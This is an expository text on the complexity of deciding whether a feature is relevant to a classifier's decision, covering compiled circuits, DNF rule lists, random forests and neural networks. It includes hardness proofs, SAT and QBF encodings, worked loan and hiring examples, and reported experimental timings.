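*Proof.* Suppose an assignment satisfies Φ. Let W consist of t, p_j for every true variable y_j, and q_j for every false one. An input that agrees with the all-ones input on W can get class 0 only if every pair differs, which forces p_j to equal the value of y_j. Since t = 1, class 0 would also require some clause to be false, but the assignment satisfies every clause. So W is sufficient. Without t, W is not sufficient, because setting t and all the digits to 0 and making every pair differ gives class 0. So W is a witness set for t.

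Conversely, let W be a witness set for t. It cannot contain both features of a pair, because fixing both at 1 would make the prediction 1 for either value of t. Since W \ {t} is not sufficient, some input that agrees with the all-ones input on W \ {t} has class 0. Because W is sufficient, that input has t = 0, so all its digits are 0. W would fix any digit it contained at 1, so it contains no digits.

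Now make y_j true if p_j is in W and false otherwise. For any clause, take the input with t = 1, the number of that clause, p_j equal to the value of y_j, and q_j equal to the opposite. This input agrees with the all-ones input on W, so it has class 1, and the clause is true. The assignment satisfies every clause. ∎

For the formula (a or b) and (not a or b), the set {t, p_b} is a minimal sufficient explanation. It encodes that b is true and leaves a unspecified.

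If the argument is correct, relevancy is also NP-complete for SDDs, since every OBDD is an SDD, and an auditor who requires an ordered diagram would still face hard cases. The proof for FBDDs does not imply the SDD result, because FBDDs and SDDs are not comparable. Even if the argument has a flaw, relevancy for OBDDs and SDDs is in NP, so a single call to a SAT solver can decide it.

### Turning the question into a formula

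Huang and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers*, showed how to write this call for SDDs, and Huang and colleagues extended the method to d-DNNF circuits later that year. The solver looks for a witness set W for t. The formula has two kinds of variables:

- A *selector* s_i for each feature i, which is true if i is in W.
- A *node variable* for each node of the circuit, which is true if the part of the circuit below the node can still equal 1 when the features outside W vary.

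Suppose the input v has class 0. The rules for the node variables follow the circuit upwards:

1. At a leaf whose condition holds at v, the variable is true.
2. At a leaf whose condition fails at v, the variable is true exactly when the feature is free, meaning that s_i is false.
3. At an "or" gate, it is true if it is true for at least one input of the gate.
4. At an "and" gate, it is true if it is true for all inputs. The inputs share no features, so the free features can make each of them 1 independently.

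The formula contains this set of rules twice. In one copy, the root variable must be false, so W is sufficient. The other copy treats t as free regardless of the value of its selector s_t, and its root variable must be true, so W \ {t} is not sufficient. The formula also requires s_t to be true. Any satisfying assignment gives a witness set, which the deletion procedure reduces to a minimal explanation that contains t.

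In the running example with target feature 3, the first copy simplifies to "s1 and (s3 or s4)" and the second to "not s1 or not s4". Together with the requirement s3, these make s1 true and s4 false, while s2 can be either. The solver therefore returns {1, 3} or {1, 2, 3}, and both lead to the explanation {1, 3}. Huang and colleagues write that solving the formula could also yield {1, 4}, but the requirement s3 rules this out.

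Huang and Marques-Silva compare this with an encoding that looks for a minimal explanation directly. That encoding needs one copy of the circuit for each feature, to show that the feature is not superfluous, plus one more. With 513 features, the most in the experiments below, it needs 514 copies instead of 2. Two copies took about 91,000 clauses on average, so 514 would take roughly 23 million.

The rules do not require the inputs of an "or" gate to exclude one another, but they do assume that v has class 0. If v has class 1, the solver needs a circuit for the opposite prediction. For a decision diagram, one can get this circuit by swapping the labels of the leaves. For an SDD, one keeps the cases and negates the attached parts. There is no such method for d-DNNF circuits in general, and Huang and colleagues assume that circuits for both classes are available.

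Huang and Marques-Silva present the running example as a hiring model. Features 1 to 4 indicate whether the applicant went to a top university, is young, is male and has work experience. Ella is a young woman with work experience but no degree from a top university, and the model rejects her. The solver finds the explanation that she is not male and did not go to a top university, and Huang and Marques-Silva conclude from this that the model is biased.

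Ella's case doesn't need the solver. Changing only her gender gets her accepted, so one extra run of the model shows that gender is necessary. The solver helps with an applicant (input (0, 1, 0, 0)) who is like Ella but has no work experience. A man with this applicant's other attributes would also be rejected, so the one-feature test doesn't detect gender, but gender is still relevant because it appears in the explanation {1, 3}.

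### Results on SDDs

Huang and colleagues tested the encoding on SDDs that a program called LearnSDD had learned from 11 public datasets. For each SDD, they generated 100 random inputs of class 0 and picked a random target feature for each:

| Dataset | Features | Nodes | Relevant | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 415 | 8,863 | 97% | 3.5 s | 56.4 s |
| Audio | 272 | 7,224 | 88% | 22.0 s | 663.1 s |
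| DNA | 513 | 8,570 | 91% | 11.0 s | 86.3 s |
| Jester | 254 | 7,857 | 85% | 22.7 s | 362.1 s |
| KDD | 306 | 8,109 | 99% | 2.8 s | 111.2 s |
| Mushrooms | 248 | 7,096 | 91% | 15.8 s | 266.3 s |
| Netflix | 292 | 7,039 | 94% | 4.2 s | 105.7 s |
| NLTCS | 183 | 6,661 | 100% | 0.5 s | 1.4 s |
| Plants | 244 | 6,724 | 97% | 20.6 s | 950.7 s |
| RCV-1 | 410 | 9,472 | 90% | 11.2 s | 153.6 s |
| Retail | 341 | 3,704 | 87% | 1.1 s | 1.8 s |

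These models have far more features than the monotone networks in the previous section, which had at most 14. A few queries were far slower than the averages suggest. The 100 queries on Plants took about 2,060 seconds in total, and one of them took nearly half of that time. Size does not explain the difference, since the Plants SDD has fewer nodes than eight of the others.

At least 85% of the answers were "yes" on every dataset, so the experiment gives less evidence about how long it takes to show that a feature is irrelevant. Huang and colleagues do not report separate times for "yes" and "no" answers. They left out inputs of class 1 because these need a second compiled circuit, which may differ in size. The datasets are benchmarks for learning probability distributions, and the inputs were random, so the queries may not resemble those about real decisions.

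### What compilation gives an auditor

For neural networks and random forests, the general upper bound for relevancy is Σ2P, but after compilation one SAT call is enough. Capdevielle and Cifuentes argue for studying these simple forms because an auditor with many decisions to examine can compile the classifier once and then query the result repeatedly. Compiled forms also make counting easy. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) notes that counting the inputs of class 1 takes linear time for an OBDD. The score that ranks features by usefulness relies on this kind of count.

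Compilation does little for necessity, because the one-feature test already works on the original model.

The main drawback of compilation is the size of the result. *noDice* (2026), a paper on inference for probabilistic programs, cites two classic results about ordered diagrams. Finding the best order of the features is NP-hard, and for some functions the diagram is exponentially large in every order. An auditor's compilation may therefore run for a long time without finishing.

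Merging several OBDDs into one can produce a very large diagram. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) gives an algorithm for merging OBDDs that decide by majority vote and all use the same variable order. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of diagrams, but the exponent grows with that number. The straightforward merger follows all the diagrams at once and can need a node for every combination of their positions. Three diagrams of 100 nodes each have up to a million combinations, and ten have up to 10^20.

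An auditor could compile a smaller model that only approximates the original, but a feature's relevancy can differ between the two. If the approximation drops a feature that the original rarely uses, the solver will correctly find that feature irrelevant in the approximation, even though it may have led the original to refuse a loan.

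## Relevance in rule-based (DNF) classifiers

A DNF classifier is a list of rules, each a combination of conditions such as "has a job and owns a home", and it predicts 1 when at least one rule applies. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is harder for a DNF classifier than for a compiled circuit, even though people can read the rules line by line and the circuit may have thousands of nodes. The problem is Σ2P-complete for DNF classifiers, whereas one SAT call is enough for a compiled circuit. It is at least as hard for random forests and neural networks, because they can represent any list of rules.

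### Hypotheses in logic-based abduction

An abduction problem consists of a background theory, a list of hypotheses and an observation to explain. An explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, implies the observation. A hypothesis is relevant if it occurs in some minimal explanation and necessary if it occurs in every one.

Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva, in *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification*, trace the relevancy problem for classifiers to three works on abduction, including Friedrich, Gottlob and Nejdl's *Hypothesis Classification, Abductive Diagnosis and Therapy* (1990) and Selman and Levesque's *Abductive and Default Reasoning* (1990). Selman and Levesque started from the ATMS, a popular procedure that lists every explanation of an observation. The ATMS takes exponential time in the worst case, but the known proof relied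 on observations with exponentially many explanations, so the long running time might have been due only to the length of the list.

Selman and Levesque showed that deciding whether any explanation contains a given hypothesis is NP-hard, even though the answer is only "yes" or "no". They also found that some non-trivial explanations are quick to generate, but that generating even one is NP-hard if it may use only hypotheses from a given set.

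The third work, *The Complexity of Logic-Based Abduction* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1995), settled the general case. The table gives the complexity for three kinds of theory. A Horn rule has the form "if these facts hold, then that one holds", and a prohibition has the form "these facts cannot all hold together". Π2P contains questions of the form "does every choice have some reply?", which are the complements of the questions in Σ2P, just as coNP contains the complements of those in NP.

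| Background theory | Does an explanation exist? | Is a hypothesis relevant? | Is a hypothesis necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any propositional theory | Σ2P-complete | Σ2P-complete | Π2P-complete |
| Horn rules and prohibitions | NP-complete | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Horn rules only | in P | NP-complete | in P |

A hypothesis h is necessary exactly when the other hypotheses contain no explanation, so deciding necessity has the complementary complexity to deciding whether an explanation exists. Deciding existence is hard when hypotheses can contradict one another. Suppose a car does not start, and the hypotheses are "the tank is empty", "the battery is flat" and "the battery is new". Under the theory, an empty tank or a flat battery prevents the car from starting, and a new battery is not flat, so the last two hypotheses contradict each other.

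The empty tank is not necessary, because "the battery is flat" is an explanation by itself. Testing the other two hypotheses together would wrongly suggest that the empty tank is necessary, because they contradict the theory and so together explain nothing. With many hypotheses, we have to search for a subset that is both consistent with the theory and strong enough to explain the observation.

Explaining a classifier's decision is also an abduction problem. The theory describes the function κ, the hypotheses are "feature i has the value v_i", and the observation is the class c. All these hypotheses are true of the input v, so they cannot contradict one another. A sufficient set of hypotheses therefore stays consistent and sufficient when others are added. This justifies the one-feature test, in which t is necessary exactly when all the other features together are insufficient. It also follows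 that every decision has an explanation, whereas an observation in general abduction may have none.

Relevancy stays hard to decide even without contradictions, because explanations must be minimal. The proof for monotone classifiers shows this for Horn rules, since we can write the classifier in that proof as a set of Horn rules: "x_i and x_(i+k) give class 1", "x_i meets clause j" for every clause that contains x_i, and "x0 and all clauses met give class 1". Feature 0 is a relevant hypothesis exactly when the original formula is satisfiable.

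### An easy class and a hard class

For a DNF classifier, the difficulty depends on which class the input has.

If the prediction is 0, deciding whether a feature is relevant takes polynomial time. For each rule, we collect the set of features on which the input fails it, and the minimal sets are the contrastive explanations. The method is the same as for DNF classifiers without negations, except that we first delete rules that no input can satisfy, such as "owns a home and does not own a home".

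If the prediction is 1, at least one rule applies, and an auditor might expect the features in that rule to be the relevant ones. Consider a lender with two rules for granting a loan:

- The applicant owns a home and has a job.
- The applicant does not own a home and has a guarantor.

An applicant who owns a home, has a job and has a guarantor satisfies only the home-and-job rule. One minimal sufficient explanation is {home, job}. Another is {job, guarantor}, because an applicant with both gets the loan whether or not they own a home, through one rule or the other. The guarantor is therefore relevant, although the only rule that applies does not include it.

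A feature can also be irrelevant to a decision even though it appears in the rule that applies. Suppose a loan is granted under the rules "has a job and is married" and "has a job and is not married". A married applicant with a job satisfies the first rule, but {job} is the only minimal sufficient explanation for the approval. Marital status is irrelevant to every decision under these rules.

In both examples, a set of features is sufficient because several rules together cover all the remaining cases. Checking sufficiency in general means deciding whether a DNF formula is always true, which is coNP-complete. For an input of class 0, a sufficient set must prevent each rule, taken separately, from being met.

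How the lender writes the model determines which applicants' features are hard to check for relevance. If the rules list grounds for granting a loan, refused applicants have class 0, and an auditor can check all their features quickly. If the rules list grounds for refusal, refused applicants have class 1, and the check is hard. Converting one list into the other can produce an exponentially longer list.

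### Clauses that cause a contradiction

Huang and colleagues gave a hardness proof for DNF classifiers in their 2021 paper. They relied on a problem about unsatisfiable formulas. A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* (MUS) of a CNF formula is a set of its clauses that no assignment satisfies, but that becomes satisfiable when any one clause is removed. For example, take these five clauses:

1. a
2. not a or b
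3. not b
4. not a
5. c

The minimal unsatisfiable subsets (MUSes) are {1, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. They are analogous to minimal sufficient explanations, with clauses in place of features and unsatisfiability in place of sufficiency. A clause is in every MUS exactly when deleting it makes the formula satisfiable, as with clause 1, so one SAT call decides necessity here too. Clause 5 is in neither MUS. Deciding whether a clause is in at least one MUS is Σ2P-hard, a result Huang and colleagues credit to Liberatore (2005).

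The proof turns the clauses into rules. Each clause j gets a selector feature s_j, and its rule applies when s_j = 1 and the clause is false. According to the proof sketch, a clause is in some MUS exactly when its selector is in some *prime implicant* of this classifier, which is a minimal combination of feature values that guarantees class 1. A minimal sufficient explanation is a prime implicant that agrees with the input.

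The claim is not correct as it stands. In the example, s5 = 1 and c = 0 guarantee class 1, because clause 5 is then selected and false. Neither value is enough alone, so together they form a prime implicant that contains s5, although clause 5 is in no MUS. The sketch omits prime implicants that fix some of the formula's own variables.

We can close the gap by letting a, b and c each take a third value, "unset", besides 0 and 1, and adding a rule for each that predicts 1 whenever it is unset. Consider the input in which a, b and c are unset and every selector is 1.

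Fixing any one variable at "unset" guarantees class 1, so each variable is a minimal sufficient explanation on its own, and all other minimal explanations contain only selectors. A set of selectors is sufficient exactly when the selected clauses are jointly unsatisfiable, meaning that every assignment of 0s and 1s to the variables makes at least one of these clauses false. The minimal sufficient explanations in the example are therefore {a}, {b}, {c}, {s1, s4} and {s1, s2, s3}, so s5 is irrelevant.

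This proves that relevancy is Σ2P-hard for rule lists over three-valued features. The construction relies on the spare third value, so yes/no features need a different one.

### Proof for yes/no features

The standard Σ2P-complete problem concerns a DNF formula ψ with two groups of variables, x1, …, xk and y1, …, yl. The question is whether some assignment to the x variables makes ψ true for every assignment to the y variables. We write this as "some x, for all y, ψ". The following construction turns it into a question about relevancy:

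1. For each x_i, create two binary features, p_i for "x_i is true" and n_i for "x_i is false". Create one binary feature for each y_j, and add the target feature t.
2. *Pair rules:* for each i, predict 1 if p_i = 0 and n_i = 0.
3. *Cover rules:* for each j, predict 1 if t = 1 and y_j = 0.
4. *Formula rules:* for each term of ψ, predict 1 if t = 0 and the term holds, with "x_i" read as p_i = 1 and "not x_i" read as n_i = 1.
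5. If no rule applies, predict 0. Take the input in which every feature is 0, and ask whether t is relevant.

The pair rules assign the input class 1. If the formula has 100 variables of each kind and 400 terms, the classifier has 301 features and 600 rules.

*Theorem.* Feature t is relevant for the all-zeros input exactly when "some x, for all y, ψ" is true.

*Proof.* A feature is relevant exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation, so we look for minimal sets of changes that contain t. Changing a set D of features means setting them to 1 and leaving all others at 0.

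Suppose D contains t, so the formula rules do not apply. The cover rules do not apply exactly when D contains every y feature, and the pair rules do not apply exactly when D contains at least one feature from each pair. So D changes the prediction to 0 exactly when it meets both conditions. If D is minimal, it contains exactly one feature from each pair, since a second one could be dropped. D then describes an assignment to the x variables, with x_i true if p_i is in D and false if n_i is in D.

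It remains to see when such a D is minimal. No proper subset of D that contains t changes the prediction, because it would lack a y feature or a whole pair. A subset without t must also keep the chosen feature of each pair, but it can contain any selection of the y features. Each selection corresponds to an assignment to the y variables, and the prediction changes exactly when ψ is false for the two assignments together. D is therefore minimal exactly when ψ is true for every assignment to the y variables. A contrastive explanation that contains t exists exactly when some assignment to the x variables has this property. ∎

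The cover rules account for the "for all y" part. Changing t helps only if all the y features change with it, so any minimal set of changes that includes t also includes every y feature. Such a set is minimal only if none of the 2^l selections of y features would have worked without t.

An assignment that makes ψ true for all y also gives a witness set W, which contains t and, for each pair, the feature that the assignment makes false (n_i if x_i is true, p_i if x_i is false). With these features fixed at 0, a pair rule applies if any other pair feature is 0. If all the other pair features are 1, some formula rule applies, whatever values the y features take. So W is sufficient. If t is free, the input can have t = 1, every y feature at 1 and every free pair feature at 1, and then no rule applies.

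The sufficiency check for a DNF classifier is in coNP, so the general upper bound puts relevancy in Σ2P. Together with the theorem, this makes relevancy Σ2P-complete.

### Two formulas worked through

With one x variable and one y variable, the classifier has only the features p, n, y and t. For the formula (x and y) or (x and not y), the rules are:

- p = 0 and n = 0
- t = 1 and y = 0
- t = 0 and p = 1 and y = 1
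- t = 0 and p = 1 and y = 0

Making x true satisfies this formula for both values of y, so t should be relevant. The set {n, t} is indeed sufficient for the all-zeros input. When n and t stay at 0, the pair rule applies if p is 0, and if p is 1, one of the two formula rules applies, depending on y. The set {n} is not sufficient, because no rule applies when n is 0 and p, y and t are all 1.

The formula (x and y) or (not x and not y) is true when x and y are equal. For either value of x, some value of y makes the formula false, so t should be irrelevant. The formula rules are now "t = 0 and p = 1 and y = 1" and "t = 0 and n = 1 and y = 0". Changing p alone changes the prediction, because neither formula rule applies when p is 1 and n, y and t are 0. Changing n and y together also changes it. The two sets of changes that include t, {p, t, y} and {n, t, y}, each contain one of these smaller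 sets, so neither is minimal.

| | (x and y) or (x and not y) | (x and y) or (not x and not y) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of x that works for every y | true | none |
| Contrastive explanations | {n}, {p, t, y} | {p}, {n, y} |
| Minimal sufficient explanations | {n, p}, {n, t}, {n, y} | {n, p}, {p, y} |
| Feature t | relevant | irrelevant |

### Random forests and boosted trees

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* concludes that relevancy is also Σ2P-hard for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, because a DNF classifier has a short translation into each of them.

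A random forest is a collection of decision trees that decide by majority vote. A DNF classifier with m rules can be converted into a random forest with one small tree per rule, which votes 1 if the rule applies and 0 otherwise, and m − 1 trees that always vote 1. If no rule applies, class 1 gets m − 1 of the 2m − 1 votes, one short of a majority. If at least one rule applies, class 1 gets at least m votes and wins. The forest makes the same predictions as the rules, so the same features are relevant for both.

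For the classifier with 600 rules, this gives 1,199 trees. The problem "some x, for all y, ψ" remains Σ2P-complete when each term of ψ has at most three conditions, so each rule in the construction has at most four, and no tree needs a depth above four. Limiting depth keeps a single decision tree small enough to analyse exhaustively, but it does not make relevance easy to decide for a forest.

The number of trees matters more. As with OBDDs, one can merge a fixed number of trees in polynomial time, by attaching a copy of the next tree to every leaf of the previous one. The path-set algorithm then applies to the merged tree, but this tree can be as large as the product of the original sizes, so the method is practical only for a handful of trees.

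Deciding feature relevancy is Σ2P-hard for both predictions of a forest, whereas DNF classifiers have one easy class. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 in every tree reverses each vote, and therefore the majority, but leaves the explanations unchanged, so hardness for one prediction carries over to the other.

Boosted trees add up numerical scores instead of votes. Each DNF rule becomes a tree that contributes 1 if the rule applies and 0 otherwise, and the model predicts 1 if the total is at least 1/2. A decision list tries rules in order and uses the first that applies. A DNF classifier is already a decision list in which every rule predicts 1 and the default is 0, so it needs no translation.

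Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva prove that relevancy is Σ2P-complete for any family of classifiers where it is Σ2P-hard and the simpler question of whether any input gets a given class is in NP. This simpler question is NP-complete for forests and neural networks, and in P for decision trees and classifiers based on a single weighted sum.

### Neural networks

A neural network with one hidden layer can represent a list of rules over yes/no features. Each rule gets one ReLU unit. The unit adds up the features that the rule requires to be 1, subtracts the features that it requires to be 0, then subtracts the number of features required to be 1 and adds 1.

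For the rule "t = 0 and p = 1 and y = 1", the sum is p + y − t − 1. It equals 1 when the rule applies, so the unit outputs 1. Otherwise it is at most 0, and the unit outputs 0. The network predicts 1 if the total output of its units is above 0.

If the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, this network no longer matches the rules. For instance, setting p = n = 1/2 makes the unit for the pair rule output 0, which avoids the rule without choosing a value for x. Two more units per feature prevent this. For a feature with value z, one unit outputs z and the other outputs max(0, 2z − 1). Their difference is 0 when z is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

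Adding these differences to the total puts every input with a fractional value in class 1, so the inputs in class 0 are exactly those that the rules assign to class 0. Since the all-zeros input is in class 1, a set of features is sufficient for its classification exactly when no input in class 0 agrees with it on those features. The relevant features are therefore the same as before, and relevancy is also Σ2P-hard for networks with real-valued inputs.

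For the example with 600 rules and 301 features, the network has 1,202 hidden units. The inputs it assigns to class 0 are isolated points. Training would not produce such a network, but a hardness proof only requires it to be a valid instance of the problem.

Adding a hidden layer to a perceptron affects the complexity of deciding feature relevancy. A perceptron has no hidden layer and becomes monotone once we reverse the order of values for every feature with a negative weight, so deciding relevancy for perceptrons is in NP.

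### What the hardness rules out

Σ2P-hardness describes how the worst-case effort grows with the size of the classifier. Under the usual assumptions, it has two consequences for algorithm design.

- *No compact formula.* No polynomial-time translation can turn the relevancy question into a single SAT formula, as the two-copy encoding does for compiled circuits. Such a translation would put all of Σ2P into NP.
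- *No short series of SAT calls.* If an algorithm alternates between proposals and checks, the number of rounds cannot stay polynomial on every input. Otherwise a polynomial-time algorithm with a SAT solver could answer every question in Σ2P, which most complexity theorists do not believe.

Finding one explanation is easier, because the deletion procedure needs only one SAT call per feature. The problem becomes harder only when the explanation has to contain the protected feature.

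A lender or auditor can show that a feature t is relevant by presenting a witness set W and an input that proves W without t is insufficient. Anyone can use one SAT call to confirm that W is sufficient. No comparable evidence is known for irrelevance. A company may therefore have no short proof that gender is irrelevant to a refusal, unless a stronger fact is true, such as that no rule mentions gender or that gender is not useful to the model at all.

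### What it leaves open

Despite the theorem, relevancy is easy to decide for many rule lists. If no feature occurs both as a condition and as its opposite, reversing the order of some features' values removes the negations and leaves a monotone DNF classifier, for which relevancy is easy. The theorem's proof does not cover these rule lists because its construction uses every y feature and the target t in both forms.

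A short list of rules is also manageable. An input has class 0 exactly when it breaks at least one condition in every rule, so we can try every way of choosing one condition to break per rule. Each consistent choice gives a set of features to change, and the minimal sets are the contrastive explanations. For the applicant with a home, a job and a guarantor, there are four choices:

| Condition to break in the home-and-job rule | Condition to break in the guarantor rule | Features to change |
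|---|---|---|
| owns a home | does not own a home | impossible |
| owns a home | has a guarantor | home, guarantor |
| has a job | does not own a home | job |
| has a job | has a guarantor | job, guarantor |

The set {job, guarantor} contains {job}, so it is not minimal. The contrastive explanations are {job} and {home, guarantor}. All three features are relevant, and the job is necessary.

The number of choices is the product of the rule lengths. Ten rules with three conditions each give 59,049 choices, which a computer can try in moments, but fifty such rules give about 7 × 10^23.

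For larger models, the theorem does not predict how long a particular question will take. The proof uses classifiers built to encode a difficult logical problem, and there is no reason to expect a model trained on loan data to encode one. Huang and colleagues decided relevancy for random forests trained on public datasets, using a version of the guess-and-refinement search for monotone classifiers.

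## Relevance in random forests and neural networks

Deciding feature relevancy is Σ2P-hard for random forests, but Huang and colleagues did it for forests of 100 trees, usually within seconds. Their algorithm works for any classifier with a practical sufficiency check, which a SAT solver can perform for a forest. For neural networks, exact checks are still so slow that most published work only computes individual explanations.

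### A forest of three trees

In *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification*, Huang and colleagues use a small forest with three features: x1 is 0 or 1, x2 is a number from 0 to 50, and x3 is 0, 1 or 2. Each tree votes for one of three classes, which we call A, B and C. The class with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the earlier letter.

- Tree 1 tests x1 first. If x1 = 1, it goes on to x3 and votes B when x3 is 1 or 2. The example does not depend on its other branches.
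- Tree 2 votes A if x3 = 2. Otherwise it votes B if x1 = 1 and C if x1 = 0.
- Tree 3 votes C if x2 is at most 20. Otherwise it votes A if x3 is 0 or 1, and B if x3 = 2.

For the input (1, 10, 1), the votes are B, B and C, so the forest predicts B. The question is whether feature 3 is relevant.

The set {1, 3} is sufficient. With x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, trees 1 and 2 both vote B, and x2 can change only the vote of tree 3. Two inputs show that no set without both features is sufficient:

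| Sets that fail | Input | Votes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {1, 2} | (1, 10, 2) | B, A, C | A, by the tie rule |
| {3}, {2, 3} | (0, 10, 1) | C from trees 2 and 3 | C |

So {1, 3} is the only minimal sufficient explanation, which makes feature 3 relevant. Feature 3 is also necessary, so the one-feature test would have found it here. Feature 2 is irrelevant, although two of the three trees test it.

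### Writing the votes as constraints

A SAT solver works with true/false variables, so we have to translate the forest into them. Huang and colleagues take the translation from a 2021 paper by Izza and Marques-Silva on explaining random forests. It has three parts:

1. *Values.* Each feature gets one variable for every value or interval that the trees can tell apart, and exactly one of them must be true. Here x2 needs only two, "at most 20" and "above 20", because the trees compare it with no other number.
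2. *Votes.* Each tree gets one variable per class, and exactly one of them must be true. Every path from the root to a leaf becomes a rule, such as "if x3 = 2, then tree 2 votes A".
3. *Counts.* Constraints on the vote variables determine which class wins.

The counts take a small trick. SAT tools have good translations for *cardinality constraints*, which require at least k variables from a list to be true. "B has more votes than A" is not of this form, because it has a count on each side. But the number of trees that do not vote A is 3 minus the votes for A. "B has more votes than A" therefore means the same as:

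(trees that vote B) + (trees that do not vote A) ≥ 4

For a forest of T trees, the right-hand side is T + 1. Against C, a tie is enough for B to win, so the right-hand side is T. At the input (1, 10, 1), the two sums are 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 2 = 4, so B wins. At (1, 10, 2), every class has one vote, so the sum against A is 1 + 2 = 3, which is too small, and B loses.

With K classes, expressing that B still wins takes K − 1 such constraints, one for each rival. Expressing that B no longer wins takes only two, because it is enough for one earlier class to tie with B or one later class to beat it.

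To check whether a set S is sufficient, we fix the value variables of the features in S, leave the others free, and require that B no longer wins. Any solution is an input that shows S is not sufficient. If the solver proves that there is no solution, S is sufficient.

One could also compile the forest into a circuit and use the methods for compiled classifiers. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) proposes a faster way to compile forests, but says that encoding the forest for a solver still handles the largest number of trees.

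### One formula with quantifiers

By the witness-set lemma, t is relevant to a decision of class B if there is *some* set S containing t such that:

- *every* input that agrees with v on S gets class B, and
- *some* input that agrees with v on S \ {t} gets another class.

A *quantified Boolean formula* (QBF) is a propositional formula in which each variable is quantified by "for some" or "for every". Specialised solvers exist for such formulas. Huang and colleagues write the relevance question as a QBF with two copies of the forest, one for each condition, as in the encoding for compiled circuits.

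If "every" ranged over the value variables, it would include combinations that describe no input, such as x3 being 0 and 2 at once. The encoding therefore numbers each feature's values in binary and applies "every" to the digits. Feature 3 has three values and needs two digits, which leaves one combination unused. The solver may assign any value to that combination, which is harmless because the other three already cover all the values.

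Relevancy has the form "some set, for every input", but the formula that the solver receives has a third layer of quantifiers. Turning the vote counts into clauses introduces auxiliary variables whose values depend on the input, so they need a "some" after the "every". Huang and colleagues also tried the opposite question, whether every set S containing t is either insufficient or still sufficient without t. This needs only two layers, but in most cases the solvers took significantly longer on it.

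### Guessing a set and checking it

The alternative to a quantified formula is a loop of ordinary SAT calls. It works like the search for monotone classifiers, except that SAT calls on the forest encoding replace the runs on the low and high inputs. A solver guesses a set P that contains t. If P is a witness set, t is relevant. Otherwise the loop adds one of two clauses and guesses again:

- If P is not sufficient, an "include" clause demands at least one feature from outside P.
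- If P is still sufficient without t, a "leave out" clause forbids having all of P \ {t}.

When no set containing t satisfies all the clauses, t is irrelevant. Software and hardware verification use the same method under the name *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*.

With feature 2 of the small forest as the target, the search can run as follows:

| Guess | Result of the check | New clause |
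|---|---|---|
| {2} | (0, 10, 1) gets class C | include 1 or 3 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 10, 2) gets class A | include 3 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 10, 1) gets class C | include 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | sufficient, with or without feature 2 | leave out 1 or 3 |

The clauses now require both 1 and 3 but also rule out any set containing both, so no set remains and feature 2 is irrelevant. With feature 3 as the target, the search ends immediately if the first guess is {1, 3}, because the input (1, 10, 2) shows that {1} is not sufficient.

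### Why the answers are correct

The argument for monotone classifiers holds for any classifier, because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. The algorithm returns a witness set with every "yes". A "no" is correct because the clauses never exclude a witness set. The "include" clauses exclude only insufficient sets, and the "leave out" clauses exclude only sets in which t is superfluous. The loop ends because each clause excludes at least the set just guessed, and only 2^(m−1) sets contain t.

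For a dataset with 36 features, 2^35 is about 34 billion, so the loop is practical only if each clause excludes many sets at once. If P has 20 features and is not sufficient, the clause excludes 2^19 sets, about half a million. If P has 12 features and t is superfluous in it, the clause excludes 2^24 sets, almost 17 million.

Shorter clauses exclude more sets of features, and a SAT solver can help shorten them. When the solver proves that S is sufficient, it can also report which of the fixed features the proof used, and the clause then needs to mention only those. Huang and colleagues suggest this refinement but ran their experiments with the unshortened clauses.

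### Results on small forests

Huang and colleagues trained forests with trees of depth 4 to 6 on 27 public datasets. For each dataset they picked 200 inputs, or all of them if there were fewer, and a random target feature for each input. They ran everything on a laptop, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per query and five hours per dataset.

Nine of the datasets have at most 16 features, and their forests have at most 30 trees. On these, Huang and colleagues compared the guess-and-check loop with two QBF solvers, DepQBF and CAQE. The table gives average seconds per query for five of the datasets, with "yes" answers before the slash and "no" answers after it:

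| Dataset | Features | Relevant | DepQBF | CAQE | Guess-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoli | 7 | 60% | 1.40 / 29.38 | 3.91 / 2.25 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| Hayes-Roth | 4 | 71% | 0.07 / 0.08 | 2.30 / 2.94 | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| Votes 84 | 16 | 97% | 66.51 / 36.46 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.05 |
| Mofn | 10 | 40% | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.22 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| New thyroid | 5 | 83% | 4.24 / 0.97 | 2.23 / 2.18 | 0.02 / 0.01 |

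The loop never averaged more than 0.05 seconds on any of the nine. It was usually at least ten times as fast as the QBF solvers, though on Mofn, DepQBF took only three or four times as long.

These problems are small enough to solve by brute force. The Ecoli data have seven features, so only 64 feature sets contain a given target, and one could check them all. DepQBF took 29 seconds on average to answer "no" on such a problem, which suggests that the QBF solvers make poor use of its structure, not that the problem is hard.

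### Results on forests of 100 trees

The other 18 datasets have 21.5 features on average, and their forests have 100 trees and between 1,426 and 10,176 nodes. The loop answered every query within the time limit. Average times per dataset ranged from 0.1 to 6.9 seconds for "yes" and from 0.1 to 62 seconds for "no". The table shows nine of the datasets, where a guess is one pass through the loop:

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Relevant | Seconds, yes | Seconds, no | Guesses, yes | Guesses, no |
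|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allbp | 29 | 3 | 47% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 65 | 261 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 95% | 3.4 | 0.4 | 38 | 16 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 2 | 98% | 6.4 | 0.6 | 1,272 | 232 |
| Kr-vs-kp | 36 | 2 | 71% | 0.6 | 20.5 | 285 | 11,261 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 2 | 90% | 0.2 | 2.8 | 46 | 1,375 |
| Ring | 20 | 2 | 68% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20 | 130 |
| Texture | 40 | 11 | 97% | 6.9 | 62.0 | 210 | 5,522 |
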